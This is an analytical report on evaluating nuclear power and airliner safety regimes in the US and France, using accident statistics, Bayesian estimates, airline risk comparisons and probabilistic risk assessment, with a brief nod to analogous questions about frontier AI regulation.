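# Evaluating nuclear and aviation safety regimes with few operators and rare accidents

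## The regulators, the firms they oversee and what an evaluation has to show

In nuclear power and airliner manufacture, one accident can kill hundreds of people or force a whole district to evacuate, but such accidents are very rare. Few companies work in these industries, and few public agencies oversee them. A safety regime consists of the rules, regulator, inspections and penalties for one industry in one jurisdiction. Governments want to know whether a regime's rules prevent accidents, and whether other rules would prevent more of them or do as well at lower cost.

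Road-safety researchers can answer a question like that by counting crashes before and after a new speed limit. Reactor and airliner accidents are too rare for this method, so evaluators have had to look for other evidence. Researchers now ask the same question about rules for frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), because that industry also has few firms and nobody wants to wait for disasters to evaluate its rules.

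### Nuclear power in the United States

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as an independent agency in 1974. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, counts 94 operating power reactors. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gave a count of 95 for the NRC's oversight programme in 2025, because the programme included the Palisades reactor in Michigan, which had regained its operating status but had not yet restarted.

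By the NRC's figures, the 94 reactors are at 54 sites, belong to 21 parent companies and have about 80 different designs. The agency considers each reactor unique, according to *Nuclear Reactors*, a chapter of its statistical digest. An evaluator can therefore compare a fair number of American operators, but will seldom find two running reactors of the same design.

The company that holds the licence bears the main responsibility for safety. The NRC grants the licence, writes the rules, inspects the plant, and can fine the company or order it to shut the reactor down. At least two NRC inspectors work permanently at each site. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch tests and repairs. The industry also partly polices itself. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, the operating companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations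 (INPO) to promote safety and reliability at their own plants. This self-policing is presumably good for safety, but it makes the effect of the NRC alone harder to measure.

### Nuclear power in France

A single state-owned utility, EDF, runs all of France's power reactors. There were 57 in 2024, according to US government figures in the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Has World’s Largest Nuclear Plant Fleet*. EDF built them in standard series, and 32 belong to the oldest series still running, with an output of 900 megawatts each. Standard designs let the operator and the regulator learn about the whole fleet from any one plant. According to *Les centrales nucléaires d’EDF* (2026), from the latest annual report of the French regulator, ASNR, standard designs also make a generic defect more serious, because a fault in design, manufacture or maintenance at one reactor may be present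 in all of them.

The regulator has changed its name and status several times. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), the regulator from 2006 to 2024, published a history of French oversight in November 2023. It begins with a commission of January 1960 that examined the installations of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). In October 1969 fuel melted in a reactor at EDF's Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux plant. The government responded in 1973 with a small safety office, the SCSIN, whose inspectors worked for the Ministry of Industry. Their technical experts worked at the IPSN, an institute created in 1976 inside the CEA, the state body that had designed the country's early reactors.

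These arrangements changed how France examined accidents. After the 1969 accident, a group of experts from EDF, the CEA and the ministry followed it up. When Saint-Laurent had another serious accident in March 1980, the IPSN wrote a formal report attributing it to a design problem. According to ASN, the institute's experts also pointed out that a Spanish plant, an exact copy of the French one, had had a similar incident in 1976 and that nobody in France had taken notice.

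The office became a directorate in 1991 and a larger one in 2002, by then answering to the ministers for industry, health and the environment. That year the government also separated the technical institute from the CEA and merged it with the radiation protection office to form IRSN. In June 2006 Parliament made the regulator independent of ministers, under the name ASN. According to ASN, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had strengthened the case for independence, but the change took another twenty years.

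How much changed in 2006 is debatable. In *A Comparison of International Regulatory Organizations and Licensing Procedures*, Bredimas and Nuttall suggested that France might have followed the letter of international advice on independence but changed little in practice. The government still issued the licences. World Nuclear News' *France's new safety authority begins work* reports that André-Claude Lacoste, who had run the old directorate, became head of the new authority.

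The latest change came on 1 January 2025, when ASN and IRSN merged under a law of May 2024 to form the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR, 2025). The merger took in ASN but only "a large part" of IRSN, according to testimony to the Assemblée nationale. Inspectors and technical experts now work for the same authority.

### Airliners

Boeing in the United States and Airbus in Europe make most of the world's large airliners. A manufacturer cannot sell a new model for passenger service until a regulator has approved the design, a step called type certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Each also validates designs the other has approved, so that American airlines can fly Airbus aircraft and European airlines can fly Boeings.

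The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft certification into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate. The two sides then settle which rules the design must meet, and the FAA adds special conditions for features that the existing rules don't cover. Next the manufacturer plans the tests, analyses or simulations that will show compliance with each regulation, and the FAA judges whether those methods are sound. While the manufacturer prepares for production, the FAA audits its factory and quality system. Prototype inspections and test flights follow. If the FAA is satisfied with the evidence, it issues the type certificate. In the last phase, a separate production certificate covers the factory's ability to build aircraft that match the approved design.

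The FAA delegates some of these checks to manufacturers' own employees, who carry them out on its behalf. American law allows this, and the FAA says it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry by itself. According to the agency's 2005 rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*, the government began delegating to whole companies in the 1950s, having previously delegated only to individuals. The 2005 rule created the present scheme, Organization Designation Authorization. Delegation makes it harder for an evaluator to separate the regulator from the firm, because some of the people who check a design are paid by the company that wants it approved. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, led investigators to examine how delegation had worked at Boeing.

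### Designs, operators, regulators and regimes

Someone who asks whether flying or nuclear power is safe may be asking about a design, an operator, a regulator or a whole regime. Evidence about one of these is often little help in judging the others. A careless operator can be running a well-designed reactor or aircraft, and plants may be run well for decades under a weak regulator. A strong regulator may also have inherited bad plants that it is slowly putting right.

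Designs offer the most experience to learn from, at least in aviation, where a popular airliner type makes thousands of flights a day. There are fewer operators to compare. The United States has 21 nuclear parent companies, but France has only EDF, so an evaluator there must compare EDF's plants with one another or EDF with companies abroad.

An evaluation of regulators has only one case per country and industry. Outsiders can still examine how a regulator works, as a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency did at the NRC in 2010, but they have no second American nuclear regulator to compare it with. A regime, which also includes the rules, the penalties and the behaviour of the firms, is a single case too. A study of American and French nuclear power therefore has two cases, however many reactors it covers. Extending the study to all 31 countries with reactors would help less than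 one might hope, because five of them have 71% of the capacity, according to US government figures in Spencer Fane's *Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2026).

Even these few cases are not fully separate. France's 1,300-megawatt reactors began from a design licensed from Westinghouse, the American manufacturer (Greenpeace, 2024); eight of the 20 followed that design and the other 12 a French adaptation of it. The Three Mile Island accident also led to modifications at French plants, and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led France to reassess the safety of its whole fleet. An accident under one regime can change the rules under all the others, which benefits the public but makes it harder to compare the regimes.

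### Exposure and the counterfactual question

A count of accidents means little without the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. For aircraft, the usual units are flights or hours flown. For nuclear power, the unit is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year, so 94 American reactors running throughout 2026 would add 94 reactor-years.

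Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and is seriously harmed, is the accident that matters most at a reactor. Its estimated chance per reactor-year is called the core damage frequency. If that frequency were one in 10,000, a figure used here only for illustration, a fleet of 94 reactors would average one such accident about every 106 years. Ten years without one would be unsurprising even under a regime with twice the risk.

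More exposure gives a better estimate of the accident rate under the rules in force, but not of the rate under different rules, which an evaluation needs. Nobody can observe how many accidents the same reactors would have had in the same years with another regulator or with none. Evaluators have to estimate this counterfactual from an earlier period, another country, plants that a new rule did not reach, or a model, and each of these substitutes can mislead.

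In its report, the NRC infers that its oversight is effective without comparing the safety record with what would have happened without that oversight. The agency tracks precursors, which are events or faults that did no serious harm but moved a plant measurably closer to an accident. Over the ten years to 2024 it found no statistically significant increase in their rate. From this it concluded that the companies' management of risk was effective and that "current agency oversight programs and licensing activities remain effective". The trend is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also be mainly due to INPO, or to companies avoiding faults because an idle reactor loses money. According to NAM, operators have also permanently closed 12 American reactors since 2013. If those reactors were more prone to faults than the rest, closing them would have improved the average without any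 help from the regulator.

The French reform of 2006 raises the same difficulty. An evaluator would need some idea of what the old directorate, also under Lacoste, would have done before crediting independence with any later gain in safety. The reactors were also ageing, and Fukushima brought new demands five years later. The change in legal status may not have altered working habits very much. Tillement and Borraz, in *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima*, describe relations among EDF, ASN and IRSN so close and stable that even Fukushima disturbed them only briefly. They offer this as a hypothesis from their fieldwork, and it concerns the years after the reform, so it does not establish how the old directorate would have behaved.

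### Outcomes, substitute measures and records of activity

Safety statistics also differ in how directly they measure harm. An outcome is the harm itself, such as a death, a release of radioactive material or a damaged core. The NRC judges its own success partly by outcomes, counting radiation exposures and releases above set thresholds, and unintended nuclear chain reactions. It met its targets in each fiscal year from 2022 to 2024, but a measure that produces the same result every year cannot show whether oversight is getting better or worse.

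A substitute measure is something more frequent than the outcome that evaluators expect to rise and fall with it. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, for example, happen often enough to compare plants and years, but their value as a measure depends on how closely they track the risk of a serious accident, and that link needs separate evidence. A company under pressure to reduce shutdowns might also do so without making the plant safer.

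Records of activity are the easiest evidence to obtain but also the weakest. The NRC spent about 5,960 hours on inspection and assessment at each operating reactor in fiscal year 2024. That figure measures the inspectors' work, but not its effect on safety. Plants with more inspection hours are not necessarily safer, because the NRC sends extra inspectors to plants whose performance has declined. A simple comparison of hours and safety problems could therefore make it look as if inspections cause the problems.

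Bredimas and Nuttall compared how seven countries approved nuclear plants, looking at the regulator's independence, consultation with outside bodies, the licensing process and the number of laws involved. These are sensible criteria for a licensing system, but they did not test whether countries that do well on them have fewer accidents. They also noted that little academic work had compared national regimes since the late 1960s.

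Scholars, regulators and auditors have used several kinds of evidence. Accident statistics relate the number of accidents to exposure. Probabilistic risk assessments combine the failure rates of parts and people to estimate how often severe accidents will occur. Precursor events show how close a plant or an aircraft has come to disaster. Regulators collect inspection findings (shortcomings that their inspectors record and grade) and performance indicators (routine figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns). Economists and engineers compare plants or aircraft affected by a change in ownership or rules with unaffected ones under the same regulator. Auditors and foreign peers examine the regulators themselves. Historians and political scientists compare national cases. After a disaster, official inquiries use documents and testimony to reconstruct what the firm and its regulator knew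 and did.

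## What accident counts can and cannot show

### Rare events and the rule of three

When accidents are few, one more or one fewer can change the accident rate a great deal. Statisticians usually use the Poisson model, which describes events that happen rarely, independently and at a steady average rate, to work out how far luck could have moved a rate. If accidents happen at a rate of λ per reactor-year and a fleet runs for E reactor-years, the model predicts λE accidents on average. The probability of exactly k accidents is (λE)^k × e^(−λE) ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

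The probability of no accident is then e^(−λE). To find the highest rate that could plausibly have produced a clean record, evaluators usually rule out any rate that would give one less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this rules out rates above 3/E. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n when nothing happens in n trials. For example, a hundred flights without a crash show only that the crash rate is probably below 3%.

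Suppose a regulator wants to show from experience alone that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Setting 3/E equal to 1/10,000 gives 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The American fleet of 94 reactors would need about 320 years. A single accident along the way would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. The whole world had accumulated only about 14,500 by 2012, according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*

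These figures assume that the Poisson model fits. The economists Escobar Rangel and Lévêque doubted that it fits reactors, because designs and operation have improved and because companies modify their plants after an accident elsewhere. If so, the accident rate isn't steady and the accidents aren't independent. Old reactor-years are then weaker evidence of today's risk than the formula implies, and the record would need to be even longer.

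### Comparing two regimes

Comparing two regimes takes far more operating experience than setting an upper limit on the risk under one. Suppose two regimes have the same number of reactor-years, but one has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years and the other 2 in 10,000. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the regimes are equally safe.

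If they are equally safe, each accident is as likely to happen under one as under the other, like the toss of a fair coin. If one is twice as risky, it should have two-thirds of the accidents. The evaluator therefore needs enough accidents to tell a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time from a fair one. The standard formula for the number is

N = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68,

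where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. About 23 of those 68 accidents would happen under the safer regime. At 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, 23 accidents take roughly 230,000 reactor-years, and the evaluator needs that much experience under each regime.

A different approximation, which compares the two rates directly, gives nearly the same answer: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² is about 235,000. A fleet the size of the American one would need about 2,400 years to reach either figure. By then the riskier regime would have had about 45 core damage accidents, and no government would keep its rules unchanged for that long.

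Large differences are much easier to detect. If one regime were ten times as risky as the other, nine accidents across both regimes would give the same 80% chance of detecting it.

### One crash in 50,000 flights

The supersonic airliner Concorde shows how little one can conclude from a short safety record. It made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003 (Downer, 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*). It had one serious accident, the crash of an Air France flight leaving Paris in July 2000, so its observed accident rate is about 1 in 50,000 flights.

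Concorde's record of one crash in 50,000 flights gives a 95% range for its true crash rate of about 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 9,000. The limits are the rates at which this record would become surprising. At the lower rate, 50,000 flights would produce 0.025 crashes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 2.5%. At the higher rate, they would produce 5.57 crashes on average, and the chance of one or none would also be 2.5%.

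In *How Safe Is It To Fly?* (2015), the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett put a passenger's risk of dying on a flight in the rich countries at about 1 in 4 million in the 1980s and 1 in 6 million in the 1990s. Both figures are below the range for Concorde, so it probably was more dangerous than ordinary airliners of its time. Its record is consistent with anywhere from about twice to more than 400 times the 1980s risk. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable and attributes this to its unconventional design. That may well be right, but one crash can't establish how much more dangerous Concorde was.

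Concorde had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Even 50,000 flights without one would have been compatible with a true rate of one fatal crash per 17,000 flights.

Popular airliners fly enough for their service records to test the reliability that engineers predict. By Downer's count, the Boeing 737 made thousands of times as many flights as Concorde over the same years. Reactors are too few and too varied in design for such a test, and Downer argues that they always will be.

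### How often reactor cores have melted

Researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate the frequency of nuclear accidents from history. In June 2011, soon after Fukushima, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche argued in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in the European Union within thirty years was a statistical certainty. They counted four destroyed reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of destroyed reactors among 143 European reactors over 30 years is 1.22.

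Escobar Rangel and Lévêque objected that no probability can exceed 1. The figure is an expected number of accidents, which under the Poisson model means a 70% chance of at least one. For the 58 reactors France then had, the same method gives 0.49 expected accidents, or a 39% chance of at least one. This corrects the arithmetic but keeps the assumption that a French reactor is as dangerous as the average of all reactors since the 1950s, including Chernobyl's.

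The estimated accident rate depends just as much on which events are counted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used Thomas Cochran's list of ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, which counts Fukushima once, and got about 1 per 1,450 reactor-years. In *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, Lévêque (2013) counted each of the three Fukushima reactors, left out an experimental reactor in Idaho, and got 1 per 1,300. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimated 1 per 3,704. Counting only Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one event each, gives about 1 per 7,250, with a 95% range from 1 per 2,000 to 1 per 60,000.

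Engineers using probabilistic risk assessments had calculated lower core damage frequencies, typically between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 by Lévêque's account. The two highest historical estimates, 1 per 1,300 and 1 per 1,450, are about seven times the top of that range. The estimate from Chernobyl and Fukushima alone is only slightly above the range, and its margin of error overlaps the engineers' figures. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) tested the industry's figures against the accident record and rejected them at a very high level of confidence. The result didn't change when Raju made reasonable allowances for differences in safety between periods and regions.

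Cochran's full list of ten core melts supports Raju. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the world should have had about 1.5 melts by 2012, and the probability of ten or more is around 3 in a million. But only three of the ten (Three Mile Island, Greifswald in East Germany and Fukushima) involved the pressurised-water or boiling-water designs that American and French companies now run. The probability of three or more melts would be up to 18% if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and less than 1 in 2,000 if it were 1 in 100,000. For these designs, then, the record is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic calculations but is only weak evidence against the more cautious ones.

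### Counting smaller accidents

An evaluator can get more data by counting less serious events. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, defined an accident as an unintended event at a nuclear facility that caused a death or at least $50,000 of damage. They found 174 such accidents between 1946 and 2014, including some at mines, fuel factories and other sites without a power reactor. They measured each accident's severity in dollars, adding $6 million for every death, and estimated rates using only those that cost more than $20 million.

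The rate per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. By 2015 it was 2 to 3 events per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a year worldwide. Any further decline after that sharp drop was too small to distinguish from chance, even with this broad definition. Rose and Sweeting had similar trouble detecting whether the industry learns from accidents. They found little or no learning, depending on the database.

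Accident rates also depend on the denominator. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, counted incidents per calendar year and found 0.55 before Three Mile Island, 3.6 between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 afterwards. The increase after Three Mile Island does not by itself show that nuclear power became less safe, because the fleet was growing fast. Wheatley and colleagues also think it plausible that companies began to report more events after that accident.

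Costs are even harder to forecast than frequencies, because a few events account for most of the total. In the 2015 version of the study, Fukushima alone made up nearly 60% of the damage since 1946. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated a 50% chance of another event at least as costly within 50 years. In the 2017 journal version, they changed that period to between 60 and 150 years.

The broad count does seem to differ between regions. From 1980 to 2014, Wheatley and colleagues recorded 31 events costing over $20 million in 4,212 North American reactor-years, and 12 in 4,813 Western European ones. The North American rate is about three times as high, and chance would produce so large a gap only about once in a thousand tries. This does not establish that American regulation was worse. The researchers searched for reports in English, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque had complained that an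 earlier list by Sovacool contained too many American incidents. The costs also include fines and lost production, so a strict regulator that keeps a faulty reactor shut can push an event over the $20 million threshold. Broader definitions provide more events to compare, but they also make the counts depend on reporting and enforcement as well as on how often things go wrong.

### What the Fukushima accident changed

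Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied four statistical models to the same ten core melts, with and without Fukushima, to examine how much one accident should change an estimate.

| Model | Rate up to 2010, per reactor-year | Rate up to 2011, per reactor-year | Effect of Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% higher |
| Constant rate, combined with engineers' estimates | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 | 8% higher |
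| Steady trend over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recent years given more weight | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44 times as high |

The constant-rate model assumes that a reactor in 1960 had the same accident risk as one in 2010, so a single accident barely changes an estimate based on half a century of experience. The model with a trend gives a very low estimate for 2010, so an accident in 2011 changes it more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred the last model, which gives less weight to old experience, because their tests rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase, but its results give the much larger figure in the table.

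At 1 in 510 per reactor-year, a world fleet of 433 reactors would average a core melt about every 14 months, but none occurred in the rest of the decade. The model's estimate would have fallen with each year without a melt, but a method whose results change so much after one event is a poor way to judge a regulator. The case for using the model also depends on how an accident is defined. In the published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) report that the independence assumption fails as the definition widens to include less serious events. With only a handful of major disasters, a test would be unlikely to detect dependence between them even if it existed.

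The second model in the table is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, an estimate of the accident rate made before looking at the record, and updates it using the record. The prior can take the form of imaginary experience, such as *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. After *y* real accidents in *E* real reactor-years, the new estimate is (*a* + *y*) ÷ (*b* + *E*).

The first large American risk study, from 1975, suggested an upper bound of about one core melt in 3,500 reactor-years. Using that estimate as a prior and adding the ten actual melts in about 15,000 reactor-years gives 11 in 18,500, or about 1 in 1,680. A 1990 NRC study implied about one in 10,000, and using that as the prior gives 11 in 25,000, or about 1 in 2,270.

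These two priors are weak, because b is smaller than the world's real experience. The same formula gives very different answers with stronger priors. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, estimated a rate of about 1 in 50,000 in 2008. If that estimate is treated as one accident in 50,000 reactor-years, the updated rate is 1 in 5,900. Someone more confident in it could treat it as ten accidents in 500,000 reactor-years, and the same ten melts would then give an updated rate of about 1 in 26,000.

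The choice of prior is therefore a judgement about how far to trust the engineers, and the accident record is too short to outweigh it. In *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) took 1 in a million as their most favourable prior for core damage without a large release of radioactivity, and 1 in 1,000 as their least favourable. They also argued that past frequencies aren't objective probabilities, because reactors, locations and regulators differ and each accident changes safety standards.

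An accident rate can fall for reasons other than regulation. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found a significant fall in the rate of core melts over time, and suggested that it might reflect stricter regulation, better technology and investment in safety. Their model uses a single number to represent all of these, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to regulators.

### Barnett's comparisons of airline safety

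Aviation offers much more exposure. Barnett has compared passenger risk across countries for decades, using accident records from sources such as the Flight Safety Foundation and passenger numbers mostly from the World Bank. He chose the country as his unit of analysis because governments set the important safety rules for airlines and airports.

His early work used the death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger who picked a flight at random would die on it. This measure weights each crash by the share of passengers who died, so a crash that kills everyone aboard counts the same whether the plane was full or half empty. It ignores distance because most accidents happen near takeoff or landing.

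In *Airline Safety*, a presentation covering 2008 to 2017, Barnett favoured measuring the death risk per boarding, which is the number of passengers who died divided by the number who boarded. Aircraft in fatal accidents had carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights, so treating every flight alike exaggerated the danger to a typical passenger.

Worldwide, the risk fell from 1 death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 per 7.9 million in 2008–2017. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in a 2024 paper that it fell further, to 1 per 13.7 million, in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

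Countries differ widely around these averages. *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (Barnett, 2010) divides the world into the traditional First World, a middle group of newly rich or industrialising countries, and the rest of the developing world. In 2000–2007, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million in the first group, 1 in 2 million in the second and 1 in 800,000 in the third. The differences between groups were far too large to be due to chance, but those within each group were not statistically significant.

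For 2008–2017, Barnett's test found no sign of differences among the First World countries, where the variation was smaller than chance alone would usually produce. It did find signs of differences within each of the other two groups. China's death risk was 1 in 79.6 million boardings, against 1 in 7.4 million for the rest of the middle group, and the Eastern European countries in the poorest group had no deaths. Barnett moved China and these Eastern European countries into the safest tier, and the three tiers then had risks of about 1 in 33 million, 1 in 7.4 million and 1 in 1.2 million.

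He couldn't run these tests on the number of deaths, because passengers die together and a few big crashes dominate the total. He used the percentage of passengers who died in each crash instead. A drawback of moving countries after seeing their records is that it makes the tiers more uniform and the gaps between them wider than they would be with the original economic groups.

In 2018–2022, the top two tiers each had a death risk of about 1 in 80 million boardings, while the risk in the third was 36.5 times that in the first. The figure for the top two tiers depends heavily on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern airliner, which accounted for 123 of their 153 passenger deaths. Without that crash, their combined risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

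Even a threefold difference in risk can be hard to confirm from a few years of data. In *Moving Up* (2013), Barnett found that the middle group's death risk per flight in 2008–2012 was three times that of the First World, but that chance could explain the gap. The two groups' risks were almost equal when measured per boarding.

A before-and-after comparison within one country doesn't separate a regulator's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the fatality rate on American airlines by 80% from its 1994–1996 level. Barnett calculated that death risk per boarding fell by 98%, from 1 in 2.2 million to 1 in 127 million in 2007–2015. But American airlines' death risk per flight in 1994–1996 was about twice the First World average for the 1990s, so some improvement was likely whatever the FAA did. First World airlines as a whole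 also became much safer over the same period. MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* (2020) reports that Barnett offered no causal explanation for the long decline in risk and welcomed research on it.

### Different airlines on the same routes

One of Barnett's own findings is evidence against reading the tiers as a ranking of regulators. On routes between First World cities and cities elsewhere, where airlines from both sides compete, the death risk per flight in 2000–2015 was 1 in 2 million on First World airlines and 1 in 2.5 million on the others.

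The First World airlines were not several times safer on these routes, as they should have been if the national figures mainly measured how well each country supervises its airlines. They also did much worse there than in their overall record, although the same home regulators were responsible for them. Barnett warned of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

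One possible explanation is that airlines on the same route share its airports, air traffic control, terrain and weather. Another is that the airlines developing countries send abroad may be their best, with newer aircraft and better-trained crews than those flying at home. In that case the national regulator might still deserve blame for poor domestic safety. There were also few crashes on these routes, so the figures can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

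The result means that a country's accident rate is weak evidence about its airline regulator in particular. Governments may still be responsible, since they also oversee airports and air traffic control. The tiers are even weaker evidence about the regulation of aircraft manufacture, because airlines in all three fly Boeing and Airbus models that the FAA and EASA have certified. Differences in certification therefore can't explain much of the gap between the tiers.

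### The differences that counts can detect

Accident counts can reveal very large differences. Barnett's figures for January 2008 to May 2015 show 9 fatal crashes in 137 million flights for First World airlines, and 54 in 29 million for airlines in the least developed group. This 28-fold difference in the crash rate is too large to be due to chance.

Accident counts show no comparable contrast among the major Western nuclear regimes. Cochran's list has no core melt in North America after 1979. The region had 4,212 reactor-years from 1980 to 2014, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its core-melt rate at about 1 in 1,400 reactor-years. Western Europe had one core melt in 4,813 reactor-years, at Saint-Laurent in 1980, which is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 860 reactor-years. The two regions could have equal risks, or either could be many times safer than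 the other.

Even in aviation, fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison of safety in the United States and the European Union. To detect a doubling of risk, an evaluator needs about 23 fatal crashes on the safer side, or about 350 million flights at the First World's 2008–2015 rate. If each side made half of all First World flights, about 9 million a year each, the study would take 38 years. The risk would probably change during that time, since Barnett found that it has roughly halved every decade in these countries.

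Barnett's ranking of the United States against the rest of the First World has changed twice. American airlines had a lower death risk per flight in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, a higher risk in the 1990s and 2000–2007, and a lower risk again in 2008–2015. He preferred to call the United States "a member in very good standing" of the group rather than claim it was safer.

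## Modelled risk and the limits of predicting reliability

Reactor parts fail far more often than reactors have serious accidents. Operators have decades of records of faults such as diesel engines failing to start, valves sticking and storms bringing down power lines. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers combine these records to estimate how often a reactor's core would suffer damage, even at a plant that has never come close to it.

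### How engineers calculate core damage frequency

The engineers first list the initiating events, the faults that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator's action could work or fail. Every path through the tree ends with the core either safe or damaged. To find the probability of a system failing, they draw a fault tree, which works back from the failure to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get its frequency. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage, across all the initiating events.

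Engineers model station blackouts, among other accidents, this way. Rubin (1988) defined a station blackout as the complete loss of alternating current at a plant, from both the grid and the emergency generators. In an example with invented numbers, a reactor loses grid power once in 25 years on average and has two diesel generators, either of which could run the safety systems. Each generator has a 1% chance of failing to start, a 2% chance of stopping too soon and a 2% chance of being out for repair, or about 5% in all. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%.

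In a blackout, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core for some hours. Suppose it works nine times in ten. If it works, the crew has a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. If it fails, they have less time and only a 40% chance. In a million reactor-years the grid would fail 40,000 times, with these results:

| What happens after the grid fails | Times in a million reactor-years | Core |
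|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 39,900 | Safe |
| Blackout; pump works; power back in time | 81 | Safe |
| Blackout; pump works; power not back in time | 9 | Damaged |
| Blackout; pump fails; power back in time | 4 | Safe |
| Blackout; pump fails; power not back in time | 6 | Damaged |

Blackouts therefore add 15 in a million, or about 1 in 67,000, to this reactor's core damage frequency.

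### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying 5% by 5% is correct only if the two generators fail independently. But generators at the same plant may share contaminated fuel, a careless mechanic or a flooded basement. Suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then 0.5% from shared causes plus 4.5% × 4.5% from separate ones, or about 0.7%. The core damage frequency from blackouts nearly triples, to 1 in 24,000.

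Adding a third generator reduces the frequency from 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 1.3 million if all three fail independently. If the shared causes disable all three, the frequency drops only from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 33,000, and further generators of the same kind would make almost no difference.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) describes several cases in which redundant parts failed together. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer was identical and had shut down for the same reason. According to Downer (2017), the safety assessments for Fukushima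 also contained mistaken assumptions about the independence of the backup generators.

Risk analysts include shared causes of failure in their models. However, they have much less data on joint failures than on single ones, and they can't assign a probability to a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

### The American safety goals

The United States began to set numerical safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident, when a presidential commission and an inquiry set up by the NRC both urged the agency to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the resulting policy, which was finalized in August 1986 and has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from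 all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If 5 in 10,000 people died in other accidents each year, for example, the first limit would be 1 in 2 million a year.

Neither objective mentions core damage. A 1983 trial version had included a limit on core melts of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the NRC's commissioners left it out in 1986. In 1990 they brought back a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 as a "subsidiary benchmark" for judging the regulations meant to prevent accidents. The 1986 policy also proposed limiting large releases of radioactivity to less than one in a million reactor-years. The staff tried for years to define a large release and gave up in 1993, after finding that the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

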